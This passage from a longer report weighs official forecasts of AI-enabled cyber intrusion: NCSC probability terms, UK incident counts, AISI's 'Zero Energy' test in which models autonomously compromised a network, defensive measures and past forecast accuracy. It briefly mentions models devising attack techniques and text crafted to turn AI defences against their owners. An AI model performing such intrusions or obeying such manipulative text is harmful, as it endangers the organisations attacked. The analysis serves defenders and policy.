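The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, published on 3 November 2026 with the agency's annual review, projects the threat from AI up to 2028. NCSC analysts combine classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. The table gives the probability ranges for four terms on the government's fixed scale, with judgements from 2025 and 2026 that used them.

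| Term | Probability | A judgement that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% or more | AI will make parts of intrusion more effective and efficient up to 2027 (May 2025) |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028 (November 2026) |
| Likely | 55–75% | Attackers will use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028 (June 2026) |
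| Unlikely | 25–35% | A fully automated advanced attack, from start to finish, will happen before 2027 (May 2025) |

The June judgement comes from a speech by Richard Horne, the agency's head. RUSI, a London defence think tank, summarised the speech in *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

Second-hand accounts often don't preserve the exact term. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* gives the ransomware forecast as "highly likely", while *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the trade association techUK, gives it as "likely". On the agency's scale, the chance of no such attack is at most one in five if the forecast is "highly likely" and at least one in four if it is "likely".

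The NCSC doesn't always use the probability scale consistently. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of its review, calls AI "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile activity. Eighteen months earlier, the agency was "almost certain" of something very similar. The review probably applies the scale less strictly than the agency's analysts do, since the evidence grew over that period.

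The ransomware forecast is also less dramatic than it sounds, because a single attack would fulfil it. If ten ransomware attacks hit British power stations, airports and hospitals by 2028, and each had an independent one in five chance of involving AI-powered malware, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, even though on average only two of the ten would.

Whether the forecast has come true depends largely on what "AI-powered" means. Malware that consults a model while it runs is still unusual, but two thirds of the accounts Anthropic banned had used Claude to write malicious software. If malware written with AI's help counts, the forecast may already have come true without anyone being able to tell from the victims' machines.

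### The annual review

The NCSC's annual review covers the year to 31 August 2026, so it ends just before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the agency described in November. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, the agency received 1,831 reports of attacks, gave support in 337 cases and classed 80 as nationally significant. In the previous year's review, there were 1,727 reports, 429 cases given support and 204 classed as nationally significant.

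Reports rose by 6% and nationally significant incidents fell by about 60% in a year when AI models became much better at hacking. The fall doesn't show that AI made Britain safer, because the number of serious incidents is small enough to swing from year to year and the agency may have sorted cases differently. But the counts up to August don't support the idea that better models quickly lead to more serious attacks.

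At the launch, Horne warned of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. In his view, AI lets attackers find and use weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for decades, such as equipment too old to receive updates. He didn't expect new methods of attack.

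The review's data on how attackers get in support him. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began with a flaw in a public-facing application, a deceptive message to staff, misuse of a valid account, or a flaw in a remote-access service. These routes correspond to Tilbrook's shop, its email, the clerk's password and the staff gateway.

### The response to Zero Energy

The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* appeared on 1 December, the day AISI published its results. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote that the results are not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today", according to Infosecurity Magazine. He still asked every organisation to reassess its resilience. Engadget reports that the NCSC advised treating any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

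A test that falls short of proof can still change what an organisation should do. Suppose, with invented figures, that Tilbrook's contractor had estimated a 2% yearly chance of a serious intrusion costing $100,000, for an expected loss of $2,000 a year. A service that halves the risk for $2,500 a year would reduce the expected loss by only $1,000. If the new evidence raises the chance to 6%, the same service reduces the expected loss by $3,000 and is worth buying. The difficulty is that nobody knows whether 6% is right.

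The NCSC also cautiously forecasts open-weight models of similar skill in 2027. That date fits the range implied by AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag, though AISI did not offer the estimate as a forecast. According to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, AISI thought in June that open-weight models could soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The NCSC's forecast matters because the safeguards on OpenAI's models are one of the remaining barriers to an attack. Mathur quotes AISI on two others. An attacker would first have to get into the network, and would have to avoid or outrun anyone monitoring it.

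### Two American views of the balance

Experts convened by the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, expect AI to favour attackers in the near term (*Implications of AI for Cybersecurity*, 2026). AI can reduce the number of steps needed to find flaws, build exploits and deceive people. Defenders have to check alerts, coordinate teams and install patches without breaking anything, and this work is harder to speed up.

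Evidence from 2026 supports this explanation for software that depends on volunteers, since the backlog of unpatched open-source flaws tripled between May and November. The support is weaker for large firms, because the Glasswing companies fixed flaws as quickly as before.

The National Academies think defenders could gain a long-run advantage that attackers can't easily copy. AI would continuously search a company's systems for flaws, patch them and watch for intruders, using an up-to-date picture of the whole network. Defenders can see their own systems better than any outsider can. In the experiments by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the AI defending the company network also had this better view, but it helped only as far as the AI acted on what it saw, and the AI still lost six machines.

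The National Academies consultation gives no probabilities or dates, so its "near term" could mean one year or ten. Its terms of reference excluded formal findings and recommendations. The experts also note that there is no widely accepted way to measure AI's hacking or defensive ability.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* that AI can transform American defences, but only if government and industry deploy it quickly. It recommends that every organisation that runs business software strengthen its defences within a few months, and that Congress fund help for open-source projects, small firms and local utilities. It also supports a 30-day government review of new frontier models before release.

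CSIS acknowledges that the strongest results for AI defence come from pilots and controlled settings, and it expects a dangerous period before such tools are widely used. Its report treats Mythos and GPT-5.5 as the most advanced models, so it predates the Astra models and Zero Energy. Those later results strengthen its case for urgency but add no evidence that AI defences would work. The report also says that Mythos reportedly breached classified US systems within hours, but without more detail this is weak evidence.

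### The recommended measures, stage by stage

Haigh's December list is the most specific official advice. The table sets it against the stages of an intrusion.

| Measure | Stage it addresses | Support for it |
|---|---|---|
| Take services off the internet if they don't need to be there | Finding targets, entry | Reasoning about closed ports, not yet tested against the newest models |
| Know what is connected and who owns it | Finding targets | Judgement |
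| Fix vulnerabilities within hours | Entry, gaining privileges | Tests and recorded attacks show how fast exploits appear |
| Monitor continuously and respond fast | Everything after entry | Small experiments with mixed results |
| Isolate and recover machines while critical services continue | Lateral movement, theft, damage | Isolation partly tested, recovery a judgement |
| Take offline any legacy systems that nobody can patch or monitor | Entry, lateral movement | Judgement |
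| Use passkeys and protect administrators' accounts | Entry, gaining privileges | Experiments on weak passwords; Zero Energy shows a limit |
| Keep tested backups and practise the response | Damage | Judgement |

A measure based on judgement may still be sound. Tilbrook doesn't need an experiment to know that a forgotten test server is a risk, or that it can't restore files from a broken backup.

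The advice to fix flaws within hours has the best evidence behind it, since GPT-5.6 Sol took five hours to turn a published fix into an attack. It is also much stricter than the government's own minimum, a basic security certificate called Cyber Essentials, which has required firms to install critical updates within 14 days. The certificate costs small firms £80 to £125 plus tax after a 75% discount. Tilbrook could earn it with its weekly contractor and still fall far short of Haigh's standard.

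The advice on monitoring is prominent but less well supported. Haigh recommends watching for indicators of compromise, such as known malicious files or addresses. Like signatures, these work poorly against newly written code. Fast response is a better target, since early detection often failed to save machines in the experiments with AI defenders. Small firms can get some help from the NCSC's free Early Warning service, which alerted 8,500 organisations to suspected compromises during the year.

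The AI defender that won by making every server unreachable would not have met Haigh's condition that critical services keep running. None of those experiments measured how long a business takes to recover.

A passkey is a secret key stored on the user's device that proves the user's identity without sending a password. The warehouse clerk couldn't have reused one on another website, and a fake login page couldn't have collected it. Most passkeys use signatures on the P-256 curve, which Google and Mozilla plan to abandon, so those passkeys will need replacing too. For Tilbrook, this is a much smaller risk than a leaked password.

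Protecting administrators' accounts is necessary but may not be enough. Zero Energy's network protected them, and the Astra models still reached the main administrator account, though Credential Guard was turned off.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Official forecasts about attacks have done better than official forecasts about models.

| Forecast | Who and when | Result by early December 2026 |
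|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years | NCSC, January 2024 | Unclear: nationally significant incidents went from 89 a year to 204, then 80 |
| The time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation, already days, will almost certainly shrink | NCSC, May 2025 | Correct |
| A fully automated advanced attack from start to finish is unlikely before 2027 | NCSC, May 2025 | No confirmed case, but one disputed claim |
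| AI will reveal more flaws than defenders can handle | Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC, October 2025 | Correct for open-source software |
| The length of cyber tasks that models can do doubles every eight months | AISI, November 2025 | Too slow: 4.7 months by February, then faster |
| No model released in 2026 will solve Zero Energy | AISI, 2026 | Wrong at the first test |

The incident counts are a poor test of the NCSC's January 2024 forecast because they don't separate attacks that used AI from the rest. The NCSC forecast about exploitation times was specific enough to check, and the rapid attacks on PaperCut fit it.

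The NCSC's automation forecast, which ISMS.online's *Where AI threats are heading and what to do about them* discusses, is harder to score. Sysdig's disputed account of JADEPUFFER remains unconfirmed, and the attack may not count as "advanced" because the agent used no new techniques. Even a confirmed case would not make the forecast wrong, because events the agency rates "unlikely" should happen about three times in ten. The same assessment expected only the most capable states to make full use of AI in advanced operations. Consistent with this, GTG-1002, the most elaborate recorded campaign, came from a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state.

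Whitehouse's forecast was the most useful of these because he identified people's capacity to respond as the bottleneck. According to The Independent's *AI will ‘pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit’*, he expected AI to show how vulnerable software was before people had that capacity. He called this "a painful correction" for organisations that can't use AI in their defence, but expected the country to end up far better off.

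New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) misjudged both current and future AI capabilities. In April 2026 it wrote that creating a working exploit was not an automated process for frontier models other than Mythos Preview. Within months, GPT-5.6 Sol was creating working exploits in tests.

AISI has acknowledged that progress in 2026 was faster than it forecast, even though it kept raising its forecasts throughout the year, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer", as Constantin reports.

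A forecaster who has used all the available evidence should be as likely to revise an estimate down as up. Three upward revisions in a row would then happen one time in eight, so they only weakly suggest that AISI has given too much weight to older, slower trends. Anyone planning from its latest estimate has some reason to allow for faster progress, though AISI may already have corrected for its earlier errors.

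### Disagreements and interests

Most of these experts, like the researchers whom Guo, Potter and their colleagues surveyed, expect AI to help attackers first and defenders later. CNAS was more optimistic about the recent past. None of them says how long the attackers' advantage will last. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collected nine published arguments for an advantage to attackers and nine for an advantage to defenders. One strong argument about slow patching could outweigh several others, so the equal totals don't mean the sides are evenly matched.

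Horne and CSIS disagree about whether AI has produced new kinds of attack. Horne holds that it has not, while CSIS lists three: cleverly worded text that turns an AI defence against its owner, poisoned data, and more convincing deception of staff. The last is an old method done better, so part of the disagreement is over what counts as new. Attacks on AI defences are new, but they affect only organisations that have such defences. Horne's view fits the recorded attacks better, but the agents in Zero Energy devised techniques of their own, which is a reason to doubt that it will hold for long.

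A commentary published by RUSI predicts that if both sides have comparable tools, the advantage will move to areas where people still contribute, such as rare skills, attacks on physical machinery and help from insiders. The prediction about machinery already looks doubtful, since Mythos Preview has completed AISI's industrial range, but insiders are harder for a model to replace.

AISI and the NCSC also have interests of their own. In autumn 2026 the British government committed £314 million to AI and cyber security programmes, including £120 million for AISI and £60 million for the first phase of a national automated defence that the NCSC helps to run. Both bodies benefit when the public takes the threat seriously. AISI also needs developers to give it models before release. But it published a failed forecast and a mistake in its own range, which an organisation trying only to impress would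 have hidden. GCHQ, the NCSC's parent agency, breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting British ones, so it has a reason to keep quiet about some flaws, which is more likely to make the NCSC's account incomplete than exaggerated.

CSIS is a non-profit organisation and could benefit from its own recommendation of more money for technical analysis outside government, including at non-profits. The National Academies have a less obvious stake, since a private charitable fund paid for their consultation.

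These bodies share much of their evidence, which is a bigger problem than any single interest. CSIS's account of autonomous attacks relies on Anthropic's report about GTG-1002, and the NCSC's December response relies on AISI's test. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each had collected its own data. The main exception is the NCSC's incident records and classified sources, and the published part of those records shows mostly old weaknesses.
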